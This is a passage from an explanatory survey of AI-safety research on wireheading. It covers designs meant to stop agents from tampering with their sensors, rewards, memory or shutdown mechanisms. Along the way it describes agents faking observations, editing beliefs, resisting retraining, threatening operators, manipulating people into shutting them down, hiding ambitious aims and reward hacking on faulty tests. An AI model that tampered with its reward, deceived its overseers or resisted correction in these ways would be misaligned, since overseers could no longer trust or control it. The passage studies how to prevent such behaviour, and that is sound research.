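The history needs to include the robot's own actions. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the bridge standing, then tapes a photograph of a bridge over its lens and sees a bridge. It would see this image whether or not the bridge was standing, so the probability stays at 0.7. If the robot had to ignore its own actions, it would treat the image as ordinary evidence. If the camera normally shows a bridge 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't, the probability would rise to about 0.98.

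### Two small worlds

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples. In the second, the world contains a hidden bit *s*, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent normally observes *s*, but it can turn on a switch that replaces the observation with any value it chooses, so the switch works as a small delusion box. At each step, the agent receives 1 if it correctly guessed the next value of *s*, and 0 otherwise.

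The agent learns that *s* differs from its observation by experimenting with the switch. Turning the switch on for a step or two changes the observation, but the old value always returns afterwards, so something other than the observation must have stored it. The designer's description, "the environment variable that is observed", therefore matches *s* in the learned model.

An agent that watches knows the next value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it earns

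$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

per step on average. If it leaves the switch on, it loses track of *s* at the next random draw and earns 0.5 per step from then on. It can make its observation show whatever it likes, but this earns nothing, because its utility depends on *s*.

This does not quite mean that the agent always watches. One look after each random draw is enough, since the value then stays the same for three more steps. An agent that looked once every four steps and kept the switch on for the other three would still earn 0.875. It has no reason to use the switch on those steps, but no reason to avoid it either. (Hibbard does not discuss this variation.)

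In Hibbard's first example, three hidden variables follow a regular cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent has to match a variable it never observes directly. Hibbard's equations imply that an agent that always observes is always right, and that missing one observation lowers its chance of being right at the next step to 0.99. He proves that the agent in this example does not use its delusion box.

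### What the design requires

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* later gave a theorem for a related design. If a utility function depends only on the "inner state", meaning the state of the world apart from any tampering with the agent's sensors, then the tampering drops out of the agent's calculation and it has no incentive to tamper. The proof takes only three lines because the assumption nearly guarantees the result, and somebody still has to write a utility function that ignores the tampering.

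Describing the goal is the hardest part of defining a model-based utility. A designer who knows the whole environment, as in chess, can define utility directly, while one who knows nothing about the environment can't define a model-based utility at all. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes, since a designer can describe people and objects in words or pictures. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps looking for a match.

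Matching the description to the wrong variable could be worse than finding no match. A good model of the riverbank contains one variable for the bridge and another for whatever is directly in front of the lens. If the description "a finished bridge in view" matches the second variable, the photograph makes it true, and the robot goes back to faking the bridge. A more accurate model would not help, because the robot isn't mistaken about anything. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that a reward for diamonds has to depend on the agent's beliefs about real diamonds, not on its beliefs about fake ones.

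Relying on the single most probable program also has a drawback. Suppose one program has a probability of 0.6 and its rival 0.4. An agent that predicts with the first program alone ignores its uncertainty about which one is right, so it sees no value in an observation that would show which one is. Hibbard suggests that in many real settings the agent should keep learning after its training, with a utility function that mixes the goal with a reward for learning. This would give the agent a reason to make the observation, but the agent would no longer care only about the goal.

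Hibbard mentions one more exception, for deterministic worlds. An agent that has learned an accurate model of such a world can predict everything that will happen, so it gains nothing from further observation. It still has no motive to fake its observations, but it would be indifferent to losing them.

Hibbard also proves that the agent won't replace its utility function with one that accepts images if the agent changes its code only for a strict gain and the environment can't read or alter that code.

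### A model-based goal that can be achieved once

The agents in both examples earn utility at every step, so they always have another guess to get right. Hibbard did not apply the design to a one-time goal, but his formula makes that fairly simple to do.

Suppose the robot's utility depends on whether a bridge stands at step 100. At any earlier step, its expected utility is the probability that a bridge will be standing at step 100. Taping a photograph over the lens doesn't raise that probability, so the robot no longer has a motive to fake what it sees. Looking at the bridge raises the probability only if the robot acts on what it sees.

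Say the robot has finished a bridge that has a 0.9 probability of standing. Inspecting it takes one step, and rebuilding takes five and succeeds with probability 0.9. An early inspection raises the chance of success from 0.9 to

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99.$$

The last useful inspection is at step 95, because a later one leaves too little time to rebuild. From step 96 on, no image can change what the robot should do, so even a tiny saving of power would justify turning off the camera. The agent in Hibbard's second example, by contrast, loses 0.375 per step by staying blind, however long it has been running.

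The robot has no motive to avoid information unless the designer simplifies the formula by counting any probability above 0.9 as success.

If the robot earns its utility at the first step when a bridge stands, the formula has an odd effect. Suppose the robot finishes a bridge at step 5 and is 90 per cent confident that it stands. Its utility at that step is 0.9. The next image settles the question. If the bridge stands, the success happened at step 5, so the robot earns nothing more and its total is 0.9. If the bridge has failed, the robot builds another that is certain to stand, earns a further 1 and ends up with 1.9. This breaks Ring and Orseau's condition that the total never exceeds 1. On average, however, the total is

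$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.9 = 1,$$

which is exactly the probability that the robot eventually succeeds. The robot therefore makes the same choices as it would if it earned exactly 1 for its first success. "Once" holds only as an average, but that is all an agent that maximises expected utility responds to.

### Tampering with the input of a reward function

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward function reads the agent's observations. Their illustration is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent earns reward for the diamonds visible in its latest view of a goal area, and it can see only four tiles at a time. If it steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and follows it around, like a little picture taped to its lens. It earns the most by collecting four fakes and then walking to the goal area. (A fifth fake would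 clear the lens.)

They analyse this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Tampering may be worthwhile if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions, through the state of its camera, to its reward.

The incentive to tamper is weaker when the agent and the reward function use the same observations, because tampering then deprives the agent of information it may need for its task. If the robot had a second camera of its own, it could fool the reward function without giving up any information. A designer who added one to keep the robot well informed would therefore make faking more attractive.

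One remedy is a reward function that depends on the entire history, including the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues show that a function of this kind can avoid the problem whenever a fixed policy can reliably do the task, because it can withhold reward if the agent departs from that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping. They admit that this is impractical, because a designer who already knows the right policy could program the agent to follow it.

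Their other remedy develops Hibbard's idea by computing reward from the agent's belief state, a summary of its history that the agent uses for prediction. Observations then matter only as evidence. But a belief state has to be in some format, and the format can change. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward depends on the first number, switching models reverses what the agent wants, although nothing in the world has changed.

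An agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may try to preserve that model, which could mean resisting training that would improve its predictions. It could also allow the change and make sure that the reward function changes to match. Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans as though it would always use its current model, and so has no incentive to influence the model it will have later.

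The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a model trained to predict observations will represent progress on the task only if some possible observations would reveal it. For example, if a robot could never look at the far side of a bridge, its model might not include beliefs about what is there.

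### Belief tampering

If utility depends on beliefs, an agent might try to change its beliefs instead of the world. Suppose the robot can either build a bridge, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or edit its memory so that it will later be certain that a bridge stands. How it chooses depends on whose beliefs it uses to evaluate the two plans:

| Plan | Probability of a bridge, according to the robot now | Average confidence the robot will have later |
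|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edit the memory | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the figure in the middle column builds the bridge, and one that maximises the figure in the last column edits its memory. Everitt and colleagues argue that none of the agents in their paper has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs, because each one evaluates its plans by its current beliefs about future states. An agent would have that incentive only if a designer made it predict its own future mental states and assign rewards to them.

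Hibbard's formula does not distinguish between the two versions, which differ only when the machine can alter its own memory. In his framework a history is always an exact record, so the average later confidence must equal the current probability, as it does in the first row. A programmer could follow the formula by having the machine read its stored confidence at step 100 and maximise that number, but the result would be the robot that edits its memory.

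Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that can make itself forget something inconvenient. In their diagram, the agent's memory affects its later reward only through its next action. Memory is therefore useful only for choosing well, and the agent has an incentive to keep it as informative as possible. A robot with a one-time goal has this incentive only while it still has a useful action to choose. After that, it has no reason to protect or corrupt its memory.

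Everitt and colleagues distinguish belief tampering from a familiar problem in systems that plan with a learned model. The planner may choose a plan that appears to work only because of an error in the model. For example, a robot's model might wrongly predict that a bridge will stand on two girders. Everitt and colleagues think this problem may be relatively harmless because it usually just makes the agent ineffective. However, a bridge built on that prediction could still injure people walking across it.

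### Learning the utility function from a reward

Hibbard's design requires the designer to write the goal in a form that fits the agent's model. This may be very hard if the goal is vague or if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, people send a reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent treats it as evidence about what those people want.

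Their scenario has one action and one reward. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a state *s*. A person or program with the true utility function *u*\* looks at the state and issues the inner reward *u*\*(*s*). The self-delusion function turns this into the observed reward *r*. If the agent has left its sensor alone, the inner and observed rewards are equal.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, *B* and *C*. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the agent will observe reward *r* there. *C*(*u*) is the probability it assigns to each candidate utility function *u*, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total probability of the candidates that give state *s* the value *r*. In effect, *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that an accurate sensor would read *r* in state *s*, while *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the actual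 sensor will.

For each state and reward that an action might lead to, the agent updates its beliefs about the utility function on that reward and then averages the state's utility over the candidates. Writing 𝔼 for an average, the value of the action is

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,r)\sim B(\cdot\mid a)}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim C(\cdot\mid s,r)}\bigl[u(s)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

This isn't enough to prevent tampering. Once the agent has observed *r*, only the utility functions with *u*(*s*) = *r* remain, so the expected utility always equals *r* and the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward.

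Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that are *consistency preserving*. An action qualifies if, in every state it might lead to, the two predictions agree for every reward:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function in which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to one in which a loss is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always read 1. It then takes the reading as proof that people wanted it to lose, so the value of the action is 1. With the restriction, the agent can't do this, because *B* gives the reading a probability of 1 and *C* gives it only 1/3. Losing without tampering with the sensor has a value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers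 the neutral position.

Their main theorem is that, for the permitted actions, the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The formula no longer contains the observed reward. When *B* and *C* agree, the agent's beliefs about the utility function after the reward must average to its present beliefs, so it can't plan to shift them in a convenient direction. It can still learn from the reward it receives.

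This works as intended for the robot. If the robot is certain that its owners value only a finished bridge, *C* assigns probability 0 to a reward of 1 in any state without a bridge, so the robot may not forge the reward. It may still try to build the bridge, even if it might fail, because it expects the reading an honest sensor would give whether or not it succeeds.

The design assumes that *B* and *C* agree in every state where the sensor is intact, that at least one action passes the restriction, and that the agent does not damage its sensor by accident. To make *B* and *C* agree, Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the sensor is certainly intact and inferring *C* from the rewards that *B* predicts there. In a toy experiment with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state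 with its sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an intact sensor.

The restriction does not guarantee an accurate sensor. In the neutral chess position, it permits a sensor stuck at 0, because both utility functions predict 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter also list a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as permitted, but their definition rules it out in the lost position, where it would show 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.

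Requiring exact agreement also creates a practical problem, because a learned estimate of *B* will nearly always be slightly off, and an agent that enforced the condition literally might have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much approximation the result can tolerate. They also warn that some candidate utility functions may assign value directly to the sensor's reading. No evidence counts against these functions, because they fit every reward the agent could ever observe. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little weight to matter.

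The biggest limitation of Everitt and Hutter's theorem, for a goal pursued over many steps, is that it covers only a single action. The scenario resembles a robot that commits to a complete plan and is then judged once. A real robot would receive evidence about its owners' wishes along the way and could influence that evidence. Everitt and Hutter leave this case to future work, so their theorem does not show that a robot taking forty actions would be safe.

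### An agent that seeks knowledge

Ring and Orseau preferred to give the agent a different kind of goal. The utility of their knowledge-seeking agent is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

and the agent counts this utility only at one point, *m* steps ahead. Since ρ(*h*) falls as candidate programs drop out, the agent tries to rule out as many of them as possible by that step. Suppose the programs still in play have a total weight of 1. A probe of the riverbed that is equally likely to show rock or sand leaves a weight of 1/2, so its expected utility is −1/2. Showing itself a fixed picture through a delusion box leaves the weight at 1 and is worth −1, provided the agent already knows that the box works.

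Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box. The argument reverses the one about the prediction-seeking agent, which used the box to avoid surprises from the river. The weights are the same as before, 2<sup>−30</sup> for the true program and 2<sup>−10</sup> for all the programs that contain a box. By using the box, the agent can at most confirm that it has one, which lowers ρ(*h*) to 2<sup>−10</sup>. To get any closer to 2<sup>−30</sup>, it has to look at the river.

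The word "consistently" is needed because an agent that is unsure whether it has a box learns something by trying it, and it loses nothing by using the box to turn its images upside down.

Although the argument determines which option is better, the difference can be minute. In this example, everything the agent could still learn about the river after reaching 2<sup>−10</sup> would raise its utility by less than 0.001. An agent that lost even that much by lifting a girder would stop investigating. Using −log ρ(*h*) as the utility would remove this problem, because every halving of the weight would then be worth the same. (Ring and Orseau do not discuss effort.)

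According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent in the version of the model where the environment can change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue this using a related agent that earns 1 whenever its prediction is wrong. If an agent sees only predictable inputs after its code is replaced, being surprised implies that its code is intact, but an agent with intact code may still not be surprised. For example, a robot locked in a shed for 100 steps earns 100 as a survival agent but may earn almost nothing as a surprise-seeker.

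This result concerns only a substitute for the knowledge-seeking agent, and it shows only that the two goals differ. The agent still has to protect its code to keep choosing its actions intelligently, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". They still conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proved that its behaviour eventually becomes optimal for some horizon functions, and he considered it an advantage that such an agent needs no teacher.

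### Noise that looks like knowledge

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that the original agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, which he thought could well be called self-delusion.

If every candidate program is deterministic, each random picture on the screen rules out the programs that would have produced a different one. The agent therefore keeps "learning", although nothing it learns helps it predict the next picture. The delusion box alone could not produce this effect, because the agent knows the program it has given the box and can predict the box's output from the real image.

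Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the flaw with an agent called KL-KSA. Its candidate programs can include randomness, and it seeks changes in its beliefs about which program is true instead of improbable observations. If *w*(*q* | *h*) is the probability it assigns to program *q*, the expected information gain from an action is

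$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid ha) \sum_q w(q \mid hao)\,\log_2 \frac{w(q \mid hao)}{w(q \mid h)}.$$

The table compares the measures for a few actions, assuming that the present weight is 1, the television shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures, and all the candidate programs assign the pictures those probabilities.

| Action | Expected −ρ | Expected −log<sub>2</sub> ρ | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
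| Show itself a fixed picture | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Check a bridge that stands with probability 0.9 | −0.82 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Probe a riverbed that is equally likely to be rock or sand | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Watch the television | −0.001 | 10 bits | 0 bits |

Both older measures rank the television first. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that seeking improbable observations is equivalent to seeking information when every environment is deterministic, so the flaw does not appear in that case.

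*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents related to AIXI, includes a test of this kind, with a source of random observations next to the agents' starting position in a grid. Two agents that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while KL-KSA ignored it.

An agent that seeks improbable observations, and so wants ρ(*h*) to be low, can also be misled if some candidate programs may stop producing output, as in the model of death. It may count the missing probability as knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example in which such an agent may not take the only action that would distinguish its two candidate environments. Orseau and colleagues say that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

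KL-KSA also has a simpler reason than the one in Statement 4 to leave the delusion box alone. Processing a signal cannot make it more informative, so once the agent knows how its box works, it cannot learn more by programming the box than it would from the unaltered image.

Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and discount are very specialised, whereas people will want agents for many different purposes. The repair does not answer this objection. A knowledge-seeking robot on the riverbank would build a bridge only if doing so would teach it more than anything else it could do. Once the robot had learned all it could from the finished bridge, it might well knock the bridge down to learn how it collapses.

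## Designs that limit, satisfy or redirect the wish for reward

A designer who can't write a utility function that depends on real bridges can instead let the robot keep wanting its reward but change what it can gain by tampering.

### A horizon that ends at the door

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that an advanced agent would spend ever more energy securing its reward depends on the agent looking far ahead. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a short-sighted agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room.

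BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left. By then it has already received all the reward it was trying to maximise, so taking over the world would not increase that reward, even if BoMAI knew exactly how to do it. The riverbank robot could not work this way, because its bridge is outside. A boxed version would design a bridge on a screen and receive a reward of 1 if the operator approved.

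The difficulty is that BoMAI has to learn how its reward works, and it could learn something false. Suppose one candidate model equates the reward with the number the operator types during the episode, and another equates it with the number in the computer's log a week later. If nobody ever alters the log, both models fit all the evidence. An agent that planned with the second would have a reason to persuade the operator to go out and arrange for a change to the log. Roughly speaking, a model is "benign" if it gives the agent no such interest in the outside world. (The log is not an example from the paper.)

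BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, and its prior penalises models for the memory they use. The model with the log has to simulate a week of the outside world, while the other has to simulate only the room. Cohen and colleagues assume more generally that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. They then prove that the probability of BoMAI planning only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more extreme. They also prove that BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor who takes over during exploratory episodes.

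The safety result depends heavily on the memory assumption. The evidence for it comes from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where those that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. This makes the assumption plausible, but comparing those environments is very different from comparing models of a room with models of the world around it. The theorem also doesn't give a time by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. Nobody can run BoMAI as they define it, because the computation is intractable.

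BoMAI can still fool its operator, because it has an incentive to produce a convincing design, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can recover after finding a fault by asking, in the next episode, for the best argument against a new proposal, which would make them better judges. This assumes that they find the fault before anyone relies on the design.

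BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The reply is that the operator can defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator.

None of this stops an agent from tampering with something inside the room, and a short horizon can make tampering more attractive. In the earlier example, the robot needs two steps to fake its images and five to build. If an episode lasts four steps, the robot can't finish building in time and would get 0 reward for trying, so it tries to fake the images, however unlikely that is to work. The episode therefore has to be long enough for the real task, and the reward process has to be out of the agent's reach.

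### Assuming the worst about anything new

An agent with a long horizon might still leave its camera alone if it feared the consequences of touching it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then judges each policy by the worst result that any of these models predicts:

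$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here 𝓜<sup>β</sup> is the set of models it keeps, and *V* is the expected discounted reward of policy π according to model ν. Say the robot has these three models, with the remaining 0.02 of its belief spread over many others:

| Model | Weight | Value of building | Value of taping up the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
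| Nobody checks the lens | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Somebody checks it, but too late | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Somebody checks it at once and switches the robot off | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its average reward uses the photograph, which is worth at least 0.90, compared with about 0.80 for building. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 must include the third model, so it values the photograph at 0 and builds. With β = 0.85, it would stop after two models and use the photograph.

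The designer doesn't have to hope that the robot thinks of a vigilant owner. For any event *E* that has never happened, one can imagine a twin of the true environment that is identical until *E* happens and pays nothing from then on. The twin makes all the same predictions as the truth until then, so the evidence can't count against it. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the twin among its models, causing *E* has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either does something else or lets a human mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent never being the first to cause *E* is at least

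$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where *w*(μ) is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment and *c<sub>E</sub>* is the twin's weight as a fraction of that. Let *E* be "the robot covers its own lens", with *w*(μ) = 0.2 and *c<sub>E</sub>* = 0.01. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, β must be at least 0.9999.

The proof works only if the agent's class of models contains the twin, so it covers only events simple enough to detect within the computing limits of that class. However, the designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent. More complicated events usually have twins with less weight, so a value of β that protects against one kind of tampering may be too low for another.

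The same reasoning applies to experiments with tampering, such as holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If nobody has done this before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent expects that in the worst case it would lose all its future reward, and nothing it might learn could make up for that.

Unfortunately, pessimism also discourages the agent from building a bridge across the river if its mentor has never built one, because that would be unprecedented too. Cohen and Hutter therefore have the agent ask its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2, while the agent chooses heads more than half the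 time in the long run.

A one-time reward does not meet one of the design's assumptions. Cohen and Hutter assume that every reward the agent actually receives exceeds some positive minimum, but the robot receives 0 at nearly every step. After its first success, no action has any value according to any model, and under the rule the robot would ask its mentor what to do at every step from then on. A small reward at each of the other steps would satisfy the assumption, but the robot would then have future rewards to protect after its success.

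### Making shutdown the goal

If an agent will go to great lengths for a single event, the designer could choose a safe event. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would press its off switch immediately if it could, so they add obstacles, which they call an unfriendly environment. For example, the designer locks the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offers to open the safe in return for work. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal also works as a trip wire for dangerous abilities.

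Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, compares giving an AI the goal of being shut down to a valve that opens when the pressure reaches a certain level. He considers adding a secondary objective for the AI to pursue if it fails to get itself shut down, or promising to shut it down after it does a reasonable job.

An AI that aims to shut down can't keep working after it succeeds, as Bostrom's paperclip-making AI could, so it would have to take any extreme precautions beforehand. For instance, it might disempower people first in case a failed attempt prevented it from ever trying again. Goldstein and Robinson think an ordinary attempt would be more reliable, because people would resist a takeover and could also respond to one by letting the AI shut down.

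The shutdown has to be permanent. An AI that wanted only a temporary one might set up defences to protect itself while it was off, particularly if it had a secondary goal to return to.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that a shutdown-seeking AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Readers of Goldstein and Robinson's draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* made the stronger objection that, when a task is difficult, causing a disaster may be a much easier way to get shut down than completing it. The AI would also have no reason to stop at threats if actual harm made shutdown more likely.

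Another reader answered that any AI whose goal depends on people's behaviour might try extortion, and that people could commit to shutting this one down at the first plausible threat. But an AI that threatens people to get a staples factory risks being shut down and so not getting the factory. A shutdown-seeking AI takes no such risk, because people's best defence is to shut it down, which is what it demands.

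Goldstein and Robinson reply that the result is still an AI that has shut down, after which its designers can improve the environment and try again. They also suggest a slow shutdown for misbehaviour, which would leave the AI with too little computing power to cause trouble but not quite turn it off. Suppose the real task takes 100 steps, while a threat takes three and works with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the task is worth 0.37 and the threat 0.87. If shutdown after a threat takes 200 steps longer, the threat is worth only 0.12, and the AI does the task. (These figures are not in the paper.)

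This works only because the AI discounts future reward, since otherwise the delay would make no difference to it. Trying again is also a poor response when the AI has caused a disaster, though it is a good one when the harm is small, as in Goldstein and Robinson's example of an AI that produces disturbing images instead of cute animals.

Whether the AI could fake its shutdown depends on what its designer rewards. Goldstein and Robinson borrow Descartes' argument that any agent that thinks can be certain it exists, so it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down. Ring and Orseau's model gives a similar result. If the survival agent's utility were reversed, so that it earned 1 when the code that runs next is an empty program, the delusion box would be no more useful to it than before.

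A trained AI may have learned a slightly different goal from the one intended. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that comes to value pressing the shutdown button. Such an AI could disconnect the button and then press it without shutting down, which is the same kind of tampering as putting a photograph over a camera lens.

The definition of shutdown can leave similar gaps. One proposal is to define it as computer usage below a threshold, but an AI that relied on a meter to measure usage could interfere with the meter. One reader of the draft asked what shutdown would mean for a program that runs as many copies, some of them modified. For agents built from language models, Goldstein and Robinson suggested counting the agent as off once it stops adding to its memory, but an agent that kept acting without keeping records would also meet that condition.

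### Paying the agent not to tamper

Developers could also give the AI what it wants. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen proposes doing this wherever it is easy, as long as nobody catches the AI undermining its developers' control. An AI that wants a high score is easy to satisfy. Even one that wants its training to reinforce its behaviour might be content with an update that the developers compute but don't deploy. In the robot example, the owners would hold up the picture of a bridge themselves.

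The developers need to find out how much to pay. Mallen's procedure starts with a typical task and a neutral outcome that the AI receives if they catch it misbehaving, such as an average reward. They choose a target fraction, say 0.99, and look for a payment *S* that makes the AI roughly indifferent between two offers:

- *S* for certain, perhaps with a bonus for good work
- a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

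They repeat this for different tasks until they can predict *S*, and then provide *S* throughout deployment. The offers must be genuine, since an AI that expects a trick has no reason to choose honestly.

If the maximum reward is 1, and a robot is sure of 0.95 for good conduct but gets 0 after a failed attempt at tampering, then tampering has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. Without the guarantee, a robot with a 0.6 chance of finishing the bridge would tamper whenever its chance of tampering successfully was above 60 per cent. Mallen multiplies the guarantee by the AI's confidence that the developers will honour it, so a robot that is 80 per cent confident has a threshold of 76 per cent.

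The chance of detection matters as well. If people notice a failed attempt with probability *d*, and the robot otherwise keeps its payment of *g*, tampering pays when its chance of success *q* satisfies

$$q + (1-q)(1-d)\,g > g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{d\,g}{1-(1-d)\,g}.$$

(This extension is not in Mallen's essay.)

| Guaranteed payment | Confidence that people will pay | Chance that they notice a failed attempt | Tampering must succeed more often than |
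|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot has 0.05 to gain and nothing to lose. The same is true if its owners pay in advance and can't take the payment back.

The proposal depends heavily on the cap on the reward. If successful tampering could bring in 10 instead of 1, a guarantee of 0.95 would deter only attempts with less than a 9.5 per cent chance of success. Mallen therefore limits the proposal to wants that take little to satisfy. The proposal fails if the AI also has ambitious aims that it hides, if it is very confident that it could take control, or if it doesn't believe the developers. Even mistaken confidence is a problem, and an AI that is sensible about artificial lotteries may still overrate its own abilities.

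Satiation can be harmful if an AI has hidden aims. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once it has its reward, the ambitious part guides almost everything it does, although it could still lose the reward if someone catches it.

A satisfied AI might also stop working. Suppose the robot gets 0.95 for good conduct and another 0.05 for a bridge, which it can build with probability 0.8. Building raises its expected reward by 0.04, but the earlier penalty of 0.01 for each of five steps takes away 0.05, so it would rather do nothing. Mallen replies that developers can measure the loss of usefulness before they deploy the AI, and that a little training might remove it. But Mallen also concedes that such training might make the AI care less about the payment. Payment is more promising for an AI that mostly wants to help and has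 an unwanted desire for high scores, since satisfying that desire would leave the AI to act on its wish to help. The robot in this example wants only reward.

Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest step. Mallen tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, offering a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing the model wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. The wording of one trial made the guaranteed option at least as good as the gamble, so choosing it would have revealed very little.

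### Training in a motive that is easy to satisfy

Satiation assumes that the AI's unwanted motive happens to be easy to satisfy. A second 2026 proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, is to train such a motive into the AI on purpose. Faulty tests in training often reward a model for hacking, which means passing without doing the task as intended. The worry is that this could teach the model something much worse than a desire for high scores, such as a general desire for power. Like a dam's spillway, which gives excess water a safe way out, the "spillway motivation" is meant to give the pressure to hack a safe outlet.

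The motive is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever standard the developers have announced. In training, the score is the reward. In deployment, the developers announce that the score will be 1 whatever the model does, so the model's other motives should determine its behavior.

The score is whatever the announced standard implies about the model's output, not a number stored on a computer. The model cares about it much as a student may care about having earned a good grade even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. A model with exactly this motive would gain nothing by altering a record. It would still exploit a bad standard, because the motive is supposed to explain hacking in training.

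The proposal works only if the model believes what its developers tell it about the score and its motive doesn't change during deployment. It also fails if hacking has become a reflex. A model that always exits a program early when tests look difficult, without thinking about the score, won't stop just because its score is safe. The wish for a high score could also replace the model's better motives during training, since that wish alone is enough to earn the maximum reward. Satisfying it would then leave little to guide the model. Trained models may not pursue reward in this way at all.

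*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports the first test of the proposal. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so a correct program failed. The model could see the test cases, so it could earn the full reward by writing their expected answers directly into its program.

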